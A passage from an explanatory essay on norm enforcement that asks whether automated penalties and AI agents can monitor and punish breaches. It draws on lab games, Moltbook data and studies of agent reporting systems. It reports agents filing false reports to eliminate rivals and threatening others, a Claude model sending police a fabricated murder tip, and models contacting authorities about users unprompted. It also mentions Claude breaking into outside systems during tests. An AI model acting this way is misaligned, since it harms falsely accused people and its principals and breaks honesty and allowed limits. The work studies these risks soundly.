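The evidence so far concerns people's willingness to obey norms. Automatic penalties might also make people less willing to sanction others, even if everyone still behaves well. A buyer who knows that the marketplace fines late sellers may see no reason to complain or go elsewhere. In the earlier deterrence model, that buyer no longer counts towards h, the share of counterparties who act on a breach. The Haifa experiment does not show whether this happens, because it counted late parents but did not measure how other parents treated them.

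Stagnaro and colleagues tested this question more directly. After the group game, their players saw that a stranger had taken money from someone else, and they could spend their own money to reduce the taker's earnings. Players who had faced inspections spent about 28% of their money on this third-party punishment, and the others spent about 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, inspections could have reduced punishment spending by up to about 4 percentage points, but not by much more.

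A survey of 707 Americans in the same work had broadly similar results. People with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more to strangers but were neither more nor less willing to punish. Living under trusted institutions doesn't seem to destroy the urge to punish, although confidence is only a rough measure of how well those institutions work.

These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The inspections were over by the time players decided whether to punish, so nobody could leave punishment to the inspector. The game also lasted only minutes, while people might spend years in markets with automated enforcement. A better test would let group members punish one another, add an automatic punisher for a long period and then remove it. If members punished less while it was there and didn't return to their earlier level afterwards, they would have lost the habit of punishing.

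People may punish less when someone else is already doing it. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015), group members differed in how cheaply they could punish. Without discussing it, they left the task to the member who could punish most cheaply, even when punishing cost that person more than it brought in. People might well leave punishment to software in the same way if it can issue fines at almost no cost.

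Whether it is harmful for people to leave penalties to software depends on what the software misses. Suppose buyers used to penalise half of all late deliveries and half of all misleading product descriptions. A marketplace then introduces software that detects and penalises 60% of late deliveries but can't judge descriptions. If buyers still penalise half of the late deliveries that the software misses, 80% are penalised in total. If buyers leave everything to the software, only 60% of late deliveries are penalised, and no misleading descriptions are. A regulator who looked only at late deliveries would see an improvement in both cases.

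People may also need practice at holding one another to account. Stagnaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) in which players first dealt repeatedly with partners they might meet again. Those who were unlikely to meet the same partner again were later less willing to help strangers or punish selfishness. Enforcing cooperation themselves thus affected players' willingness to punish, whereas central inspections had no clear effect on it. The two experiments differed in other ways, but together they suggest that central enforcement can teach people to cooperate without making them more willing to punish.

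### When a machine imposes the penalty

None of these experiments tested an AI system, so they apply to AI enforcement only by analogy. Stagnaro and colleagues' inspections come closest, because no player decided whom to inspect or how much to charge. Their results suggest that a penalty can support cooperation without a human punisher who visibly disapproves.

Traffic cameras have more in common with the Haifa fine. A camera can fine every speeding driver on a fixed scale, and nobody tells the driver off, so drivers may come to see the fine as the price of speeding on that road. But many countries also add points to the driver's licence and eventually ban repeat offenders, so a rich driver can't keep paying to speed, and drivers know that the fine is not the worst consequence. Researchers could count speeding drivers at the camera to see whether the penalty deters people there, but they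 would have to look at roads without cameras to learn whether it weakens drivers' own motive to drive safely.

Automated content moderation, in which software removes posts that break a platform's rules, usually doesn't offer users anything to buy, but it may do more to weaken their habit of enforcing norms among themselves. If a filter deletes an insult before anyone reads it, the target is spared, but nobody rebukes the author or shows other users that the community disapproves. Those users lose a chance to see whether others still enforce norms, just as people do when agents ignore silly rules. The platform could partly make up for this loss by explaining to the author whom the post would have hurt, much as Asnières-sur-Seine explained to parents the harm their lateness did.

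Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and assess people's work, raises the problem of control more directly. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that in December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. This is an anecdote without a control group, and people rather than software imposed the limit, but software that penalises every absence could easily provoke the same resentment. The experiment in which minimum requirements applied to both sides suggests that it could help to have the software check the employer's obligations too, such as paying on time.

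AI monitoring could be less crude than a fixed fine. A system that can process language could request an explanation from a late supplier, make allowances for an emergency, or send a warning before charging a fine. Suppliers might then still see lateness as breaking an obligation, rather than as something they can pay for. But the same system could read far more of a person's messages and records than any human supervisor would, and people may take that as a sign of distrust.

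Automatic penalties also remove the chance to show trust by not threatening someone. Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees were most generous when the investor could have threatened a fine and chose not to. If a marketplace fines every late seller automatically, a buyer can't make that gesture. But a rule that applies to everyone doesn't single anyone out as untrustworthy. We can't tell from the experiment how people react to such a rule when a third party applies it, because the investors chose whether to threaten their own partners and gained from whatever those partners returned.

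The business model behind an automated penalty may matter as much as the technology. A platform that keeps the fines it collects has a financial reason to punish, as does a contractor paid for each violation its AI system finds. Alam and Rai's results suggest that people who know about this incentive may learn little from the penalty about what others consider wrong.

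## Do AI agents enforce norms among themselves?

When AI agents trade with one another, often no person can notice a breach, let alone resent it. Norms will then survive only if the agents penalise breaches themselves or somebody builds a system to do it. The evidence on whether agents penalise one another comes from a social network where AI agents write the posts and from laboratory games in which players can pay to punish.

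### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, looks much like the discussion site Reddit, except that its members are AI agents and people are only supposed to watch. Agents can post, comment, follow one another, and vote posts and comments up or down. Meta bought the site on 10 March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset covering 78 days, shows no visible change in activity around that date.

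*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains how agents take part in Moltbook. An agent typically runs on OpenClaw, free software that keeps it working on its owner's computer. Moltbook supplies a file of instructions for adding the site to the agent's routine. Since 5 February, agents have fetched a checklist called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and worked through it. They check the feed, may comment on a post or write one, and then stop until the next visit, earning nothing for the activity.

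Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. Very little of this was conversation. When a post attracted comments, the first usually arrived within a minute, but 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

Agents almost never downvoted. They cast 1,084 downvotes on the 6.7 million comments and 19,340 on the posts, about 0.5% of all votes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. Voters give up nothing when they downvote, so the burden of punishing others can't explain the difference.

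The worst offenders were punished as lightly as other accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used software to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and identified the ten accounts that produced the most. Those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One account received 165 of the downvotes, and the other nine received only 53 for nearly 134,000 labeled items. The labels are broad ("manipulative" covers excessive flattery as well as threats), so many of these items may not have broken any norm that the agents shared. But they also included scams and harassment.

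### Advice and checklists

Agents may have failed to vote because voting wasn't on their checklist. Moltbook's general instructions had long recommended that agents upvote helpful posts and correct wrong ones. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the checklist to make upvoting an explicit step. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignored such advice until it became a step on the checklist.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. After the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. The data cover only four days under the new checklist, so the effect could have grown later. Fixed limits had much clearer effects. When Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions that day fell 88%, from 33 to 4.

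None of the changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues list made downvoting a step for the agents. The lack of downvotes therefore shows what happens when nobody asks agents to penalise others, which is the likelier situation in trade. It doesn't establish that agents would refuse to penalise anyone if their owners asked them to.

### Complaints without consequences

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same site, Moltbook. They studied a surge in posts about mbc-20, a system in which agents created tokens by posting short lines of code. On 9 February, these posts made up 96% of everything published on the site.

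Feng and colleagues looked for objections to token posts in 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Token posts had appeared in 47 of these. Agents in 30 of the 47 discussed the tokens, and in 21 they complained. Agents in another 60 communities discussed the tokens even though no token posts had appeared there, and in 30 of these they complained. This resembles third-party punishment, because agents in these last 30 communities objected to something that had not happened to their own community.

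These fractions leave out the communities that never raised the subject. If we include them, 45% of the affected communities and 27% of the others complained. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints in total, compared with nearly 600,000 token posts across the site, but they didn't count complaints made in comments or in other communities.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, also found verbal objections. Agents were more likely to reply with a warning when a post contained instructions for other agents, since such instructions can be malicious. Most of these posts still went unchallenged.

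Feng and colleagues describe agents as actively enforcing norms, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that they do. The two findings are compatible because the agents expressed disapproval without penalizing offenders. For example, one agent complained that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the token posts, but it didn't name an offender or ask anyone to act.

Among people, a rebuke may embarrass the offender or prompt bystanders to stop dealing with them. A program that posts token commands can't be embarrassed, and bystanders on Moltbook rarely voted against anyone. In the earlier deterrence model, complaints can raise p, the chance that a breach is discovered, but they have little effect while h, the share of others who act on it, stays close to zero.

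Complaints could still signal a readiness to punish, as mockery does among the Awá. But the signal is informative only if those who complain sometimes do punish, and there is little evidence that the agents who complained on Moltbook did.

Agents might also have punished offenders by ignoring them. Feng and colleagues found that agents seldom replied to hostile comments, and that those that did mostly stayed neutral. Shunning worked in the trading pits, but on Moltbook about 60% of all posts received no comments, so an offender could hardly have distinguished being shunned from being overlooked. Agents also had so few mutual relationships that they had little to withdraw as punishment.

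### Who was posting?

People were responsible for some of the behaviour on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that anyone with the right access key could post as a registered agent, and that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around the site's checks on agents to run large spam campaigns. People may therefore have been behind some of the token posts and some of the complaints.

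Other accounts were probably simple scripts. The busiest account still active at the end took nearly 59,000 actions, typically a hundredth of a second apart, which is far too fast for a language model to have read and considered each post. A script like that doesn't respond to disapproval, and its failure to enforce norms isn't evidence of what more capable agents would do.

Even genuine agents act within limits that their owners set. *When Agents Talk* describes files in which owners specify an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Under one set of rules in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent had to avoid strong opinions, stay away from provocative posts and disengage if another agent challenged it. An agent that followed these rules would be safe and polite, but it would never hold anyone to account.

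Forgetting and turnover can also weaken enforcement. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, although *When Agents Talk* mentions a file that owners can use to provide some. An agent that forgets who cheated it can't refuse to deal with the cheat next time. Exclusion also has no effect on agents that have already left, and 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended.

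Later data haven't resolved these problems. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Some patterns matched those on human sites, such as a few posts attracting most of the attention. But upvotes did not rise in proportion to the discussion a post received, whereas among people they tend to. Such patterns describe how agents distribute their attention, and can arise whether or not anyone penalises misconduct.

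### Paying to punish

Laboratory games avoid most of the confusion about who is acting, and they let players impose penalties that have a real effect. The usual test is what economists call a public goods game with punishment, which adds a stage to the shared-pot game that Stagnaro and colleagues used. Players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings, instead of facing central inspections.

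In a common version of the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each per round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24. Players can then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the player being punished.

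Suppose the three contributors each spend two tokens to punish the free-rider. The free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 it would have earned by cooperating. If only two of them punish, it loses 12 and ends with 32, the same as if it had cooperated. So all three must punish to make free-riding worse than cooperating, yet each would save two tokens by not punishing. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model face much the same problem.

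People do punish in these games. Without punishment, their contributions usually start at around half of what they have and then decline. With it, they contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round, according to human experiments cited in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. One token could buy either a reward of one token for another member or a punishment that cost the target three.

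| Players | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The three models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that such models often did badly. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly avoided the sanctioning group and contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. One justification it wrote was that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation.

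But the pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models. At its medium setting, o3-mini joined the sanctioning group every time and never free-rode. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but could afford only one run each for o1-preview and o3-mini's high setting, so those results could be due to chance.

The table's last column, which may matter more for norms, shows that people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. The models' preference for rewards isn't necessarily a weakness, because a reward in this game only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. If agents reward only members who contribute, a free-rider loses income, much as a dishonest supplier loses orders. But Llama agents hardly ever met a free-rider, so we can't tell from their success what they would do about a persistent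 one.

### When punishment makes things worse

In two experiments from 2026, agents could not choose their group. Teo tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Agents played in groups of four for ten rounds. Punishment lowered their final contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it had raised people's by about 12.

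One reason is that several of the models punished the wrong players. Among agents running the 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, those who contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, and researchers often explain this as revenge by free-riders who have been punished. Teo found almost no connection between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, so revenge doesn't explain the agents' behaviour.

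The largest model did mainly punish low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly. They had room to rise, since its agents were putting in only 8 of their 20 tokens by the last round. Teo argues that these models choose a strategy when they recognise the type of game and barely change it during play. If so, the models are hard to deter, in addition to being poor at deterring others.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. These agents also played in groups of four for ten rounds under nearly identical rules. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish lowered final contributions, in the worst case by more than 10 of the 20 points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

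In a typical model, each agent spent an average of 2.5 points per round on punishment. Each point spent removed three points from the punished agent, so the average agent lost 10 points a round from punishing and being punished, half of its initial allowance. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

These games may exaggerate how badly agents compare with people. Without punishment, eight of eleven models contributed more than three-quarters of their points by the end, so they had little free-riding to correct. People benefit from punishment largely because their cooperation would otherwise collapse. The results are still evidence that agents enforce norms poorly, because several models punished heavily in groups that were already cooperating and made them cooperate less.

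Bin Tareaf's agents were much better at agreeing on a convention. In ten of the twelve models, they usually settled on the same name for something without anyone enforcing it. But a seller can gain a great deal by breaking a promise, and there is no such gain in breaking a naming convention.

### Would better models enforce norms?

None of these punishment experiments used a leading model from 2026. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran theirs between January and March 2025, and Teo and Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. Bin Tareaf's one reasoning model didn't complete enough public goods games to give a result.

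Small changes in wording can also shift behaviour by more than the differences researchers want to study. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two options reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model. Asking another model to reason step by step reduced it by 99 points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied their rules and prompts for Llama and o1-mini and found broadly the same behaviour, which makes those results more reliable than the rest.

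More capable models might be easier to deter, because they respond more closely to how an action will affect them. Teo cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the final round, when nobody could retaliate. Models that respond to the absence of retaliation should also be deterred when it is likely. But if punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, these models also have a reason to leave it to someone else. A market of such agents could therefore have few that are willing to punish, even if a credible threat would deter many of them.

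Self-interested agents could still enforce norms. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers boycott a cheat when they expect others to join and have future trade to protect. The laboratory games largely lacked these conditions. They had no rulebook that defined a breach, they ended after 10 or 15 rounds, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation. A fairer test would give capable agents persistent identities, a clear rule and a long series of deals, then count how many stop buying from a cheat who offers the lowest price.

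When agents write their own rules, they seem to prefer leaving punishment to someone else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules should govern them, in 30 runs across three simulated environments. They proposed many penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would impose. They never proposed that an agent give up something of its own to punish another. Some designers already divide enforcement this way. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents only report violators, whom the system may then ban.

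## Can AI agents monitor and punish breaches on behalf of others?

Agents on Moltbook rarely penalised anyone, but a marketplace, a trade association or a regulator could give agents that job. Suppose the haulier's trade association has an agent watch for firms that ignore court orders. The agent has to find out about the packaging supplier's unpaid judgment, decide whether the supplier is in breach or appealing, and establish who controls the firm. It then has to choose a penalty, and somebody has to pay for imposing it, for example by buying another supplier's boxes at a higher price.

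Watching for breaches takes much less human work with AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person who spent a minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. The search found the four break-ins already known to Anthropic and no others as serious. But an earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic was also searching its own records, whereas a buyer's agent usually has no right to read a supplier's.

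Judging each case also becomes cheaper, but the judgments are less reliable. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt used the model GPT-5-mini to decide whether simulated agents had broken written rules. It agreed with a more expensive AI judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and tended to miss violations rather than report false ones. A boycott also requires buyers to reach the same verdict. Agents running on the same model probably would, but they would also make the same mistakes.

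AI helps less with identifying the offender. An agent can compare the histories of two accounts, but finding the person behind a disposable identity usually depends on records held by a platform or bank. AI also does little to reduce the burden of a boycott. Some people may never complain because they dread an awkward phone call, and an agent doesn't have that fear. But a principal who boycotts a supplier still has to pay more for boxes elsewhere and may have to deal with the supplier's anger or a lawsuit.

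### Punishing on a stranger's behalf

Economists use the third-party punishment game to study how willing people are to bear such costs. One player decides how to split some money with another, who has no say. An observer unaffected by the split can then pay to reduce the first player's earnings. An observer who cared only about money would never pay.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, built on four language models, with 1,159 adults. In the game, the first player divided 30 points. An observer with 10 points could give some up to wipe out the first player's earnings, and the number required varied from 0 to 9.

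People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often overall, with odds about 12 times as high as people's for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed roughly level up to 20–10, so they treated someone who took one extra point much like someone who took five.

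The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, punished more often when the price was higher. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people.

Agents like these could be useful in Hadfield and Weingast's two-buyer model, because a seller couldn't count on them to abandon a boycott to save money. But they might treat a seller whose parcel came an hour late much like one whose parcel never came. Their indifference to how much they spend on punishment also may not carry over to trade, because a model has no other use for the points it spends in a game, while a purchasing agent is told to save its principal's money.

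The models also punished more often when Liu and colleagues asked them to rate their emotions before deciding. People did too, but the increase was larger in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. Whether or not anything in the models resembles anger, it is a practical problem that one extra question in a prompt can change how severely an agent enforces a rule.

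These results seem to conflict with the public goods games, where many agents rarely punished free-riders or punished the wrong players. What the agents were asked to do may explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues' agents saw one unequal division and had to either punish or accept it. Agents in the public goods games had to work out for themselves who deserved a penalty, and agents on Moltbook weren't asked to penalise anyone.

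*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate people in a similar game, based on a 2016 human experiment. A player with $10 shared none of it, and an observer could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Another player then decided how much to entrust to the observer. 64.8% of observers punished when they knew this player would learn what they had done, compared with 48.9% when their choice was private. Cross and colleagues conclude that a wish to look trustworthy explains part of third-party punishment, but that much of it comes from a concern for fairness.

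The simulation can only suggest that conclusion about people. When the researchers left out the personas, which gave each agent a background and personality, every agent punished. All the variation came from the personas, so a different set could have produced different percentages. The agents did reproduce the main results of the human experiment. They entrusted about 22% more money to observers who had punished than to those who hadn't, compared with 36% more among people. But they did this only after the researchers added a prompt asking what kind of person their partner was. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment. Cross and colleagues say their predictions still need testing on people.

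The simulation is more informative about agents themselves. The share of agents that punished ranged from about half to all, depending on the prompt and on who was watching. The share that act on a breach (h in the earlier model) may therefore depend largely on their owners' instructions.

Cross and colleagues also found that agents could organise a boycott if they had the means. Agents contributed to a shared pot in groups of four and changed partners each round. They could send a note about a group member to that member's next partners, and two votes excluded someone from a round. Contributions rose when agents could gossip, and were highest when they could also exclude one another, as in an earlier experiment with people. But the option to exclude helped only when the prompt told agents to work out the best strategy for their long-term earnings.

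### Accusing a rival

In the third-party punishment games, observers knew what the offender had done. In a real market, observers often have to rely on somebody's accusation, and a seller who can get a competitor banned has a reason to make a false accusation.

Ye and Steinhardt studied this problem in three simulated environments. Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for simulated users' votes. Chatbots competed in pairs to give the answer that users preferred. Fishing agents shared a lake, where overfishing could ruin everyone. The agents were subject to written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report one another for breaking them.

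Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their designers wouldn't want. Ye and Steinhardt produced some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. They produced others with prompts. The mildest instruction was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to use reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest system, a single report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. The agents trained on bad advice filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to abuse the reporting system. Some wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, and a few threatened rivals or tried to recruit others to file reports.

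In the fishery, agents with the same training mostly made accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interested. A marketing agent gains by removing any rival, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most by removing those who take too many fish. False reports may therefore be less common where the accuser suffers from the breach. But agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

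An obvious remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because running a large one on every report would be too expensive. Checking reports worked better than immediate removal in all 12 combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent. But a false accuser could try again in the next round, and every attempt used up another check.

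They also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This was very effective against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes and for the checking model's errors. In one case it did worse than removing agents at random.

### Keeping a record of accusers

Ye and Steinhardt's better solution gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If v of its reports have passed the check and f have failed, its score is

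(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's score to a running total for the accused, and the system checks the accused once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent triggers a check, but an agent with a poor record has to report repeatedly or have others report the same agent.

A dishonest agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score is 12/23, or 0.52, so two more reports still trigger a check. To prevent this, the improved version makes each false report count for more than the one before. It replaces f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity of the penalty.

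When k is 3, the same agent's ten false reports count as 165, and its score falls to 12/178, or 0.07. It would need ten more reports against the same target to trigger a check on its own. An honest agent with ten true reports and one mistake scores 12/16, or 0.75, so one report from it still triggers a check.

The following table compares the systems when the misaligned agents had been trained on bad advice and insecure code. The scores measure how well each system removed rule-breakers while sparing the rest. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher scores are better.

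| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused immediately | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove accusers whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Use reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Use reliability scores with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best system made half as many wrongful removals as the simplest one at the same rate of correct removals. Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. They also usually needed less checking than a system that investigated every report, because discredited agents could no longer trigger a check as easily.

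These results come from a severe test, since probably fewer than half the participants in real markets are dishonest. In other ways the simulations were too easy. Agents couldn't leave and return under a new name. Doing so would take the dishonest agent in the example from 0.07 back to 0.67. Ye and Steinhardt also didn't test an accuser that tried to trick the checking model. The checking model could read the accused agent's recent actions, whereas a platform investigating a late delivery may have only two conflicting stories.

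The growing penalties are also hard on honest newcomers. With k at 3, an agent whose first report fails drops to 0.33 and needs six confirmed reports to get back to where it started. It stays in the market, because a false report reduces an agent's influence rather than its business. A mistaken penalty therefore does less harm, but the penalty is also a weaker deterrent.

### The Philadelphia tip

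An agent can make a false report without a dishonest motive. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" on a street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the site contained no description of the killer.

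Anthropic had set Claude to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms in general. The company believes Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The tip also named no suspect. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents will accuse people to get what they want, but good evidence that careless instructions can lead an agent to give false testimony.

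The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off Claude's internet access during internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

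Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so the police had little chance of tracing the tip themselves. A reliability score wouldn't have helped either, because an anonymous form has no record of past reports. The public criticism that followed was a kind of sanction, but it depended on Anthropic finding and admitting its model's mistake.

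One false tip does little harm if a spam filter catches it, but thousands of plausible ones would be harder to deal with. Investigators would have to waste time on them or filter tips more aggressively, which could block tips from real witnesses.

### Reporting on users

Some models have also tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* reports that Anthropic's models tried to contact the police, or took other action, when asked to do something that might be illegal. Other researchers reproduced this behaviour in Claude and in other models. The article reports no known case outside research, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 noted that it was possible.

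These tests show that a model can stop following instructions and enforce a norm against the person giving them, but they provide little evidence of how often it would be right to do so. The researchers invented the situations, so they decided what the evidence of wrongdoing meant. An agent in an office might find an email about moving money between accounts without knowing that the company's lawyers had approved the transfer. A human employee could ask a colleague, or wait a few weeks to see what happened. An outsider could also plant forged documents where a firm's agent would find them, leading it to accuse the firm.

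### Should agents be allowed to accuse?

The best argument for having agents monitor and punish breaches is that many breaches go unreported. Advertising networks fixed most of the dark pools that Vekaria and colleagues reported to them, but they needed the report to act. An agent could check every delivery and invoice, including those where the loss is too small for a person to spend time pursuing.

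But an agent that checks everything also has many more chances to be wrong. Suppose one deal in a thousand involves a breach, and an agent judges 99% of honest deals and 99% of breaches correctly. In a million deals it catches 990 of the 1,000 breaches, but it also accuses 9,990 honest traders, so about 91% of its accusations are false. A second, equally accurate check of these accusations would cut the false ones to about 100 and still confirm 980 breaches. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same model. An agent's accusation should therefore start an investigation, and no one should lose their business because of the accusation alone.

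Watching for breaches also means reading people's messages, contracts and payments. People have to tell an agent a lot for it to negotiate or keep accounts for them, and they will tell it less if it might report them. They might also switch to an agent that promises never to report anything, and the monitoring would then mostly cover people with nothing to hide. Agents that report only on their users' counterparties avoid this problem, but the counterparties never agreed to be watched.

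Someone also has to be held responsible for false accusations. DoubleVerify could sue Adalytics over its report on bots because Adalytics is a company with a name and assets, but an agent has no money of its own. If its principal has to pay, many principals will switch off reporting, which will also prevent accurate reports. If nobody has to pay, the accuser risks no money by making a false report. Making the principal liable only for careless or deliberate false reports would avoid both problems, though a court would have to decide what counts as careless when a person merely told an agent to look out for fraud. A public registry of agents' records could show who had made false reports before, but it would not compensate the victims.

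People often overlook breaches, and sometimes they are right to. A buyer may forgive a supplier whose warehouse has flooded, or say nothing about a late delivery from a firm that has been reliable for ten years. Liu and colleagues' models showed little of this restraint, since they punished someone who took one extra point about as readily as someone who took five. An agent that reports every slip could make firms reluctant to deal with anyone whose circumstances are uncertain. It could also weaken people's habit of dealing with breaches themselves, if they leave the job to software.

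People can also use discretion unfairly, however. Traders on the exchanges that Warren studied informally punished colleagues who obeyed the official rules, and a buyer who forgives an old friend may be much less patient with a newcomer. Agents could apply the same standard to friends and newcomers. Designers could make that standard more lenient, for example by having agents ignore a supplier's first three late deliveries each year. But this rule would be easier to exploit than a person's leniency, because suppliers who know it can plan to be late three times, while they can't be sure that a person will forgive them.

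## Can norms built on mutual expectations hold between people and AI agents?

People follow many norms when nobody is monitoring them, partly because they trust others to do the same. Customers in a busy bakery join the back of the line even though the staff have no time to keep order. It is less clear that people would extend this trust to an AI agent in the line, or feel they owed the agent its turn.

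### What makes queuing a norm

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that people follow a social norm only while they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the relevant group conforms. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform and may penalise those who don't. Bicchieri calls the preference for following a norm conditional because it disappears if either belief does. How many people are "enough" varies by norm and by individual.

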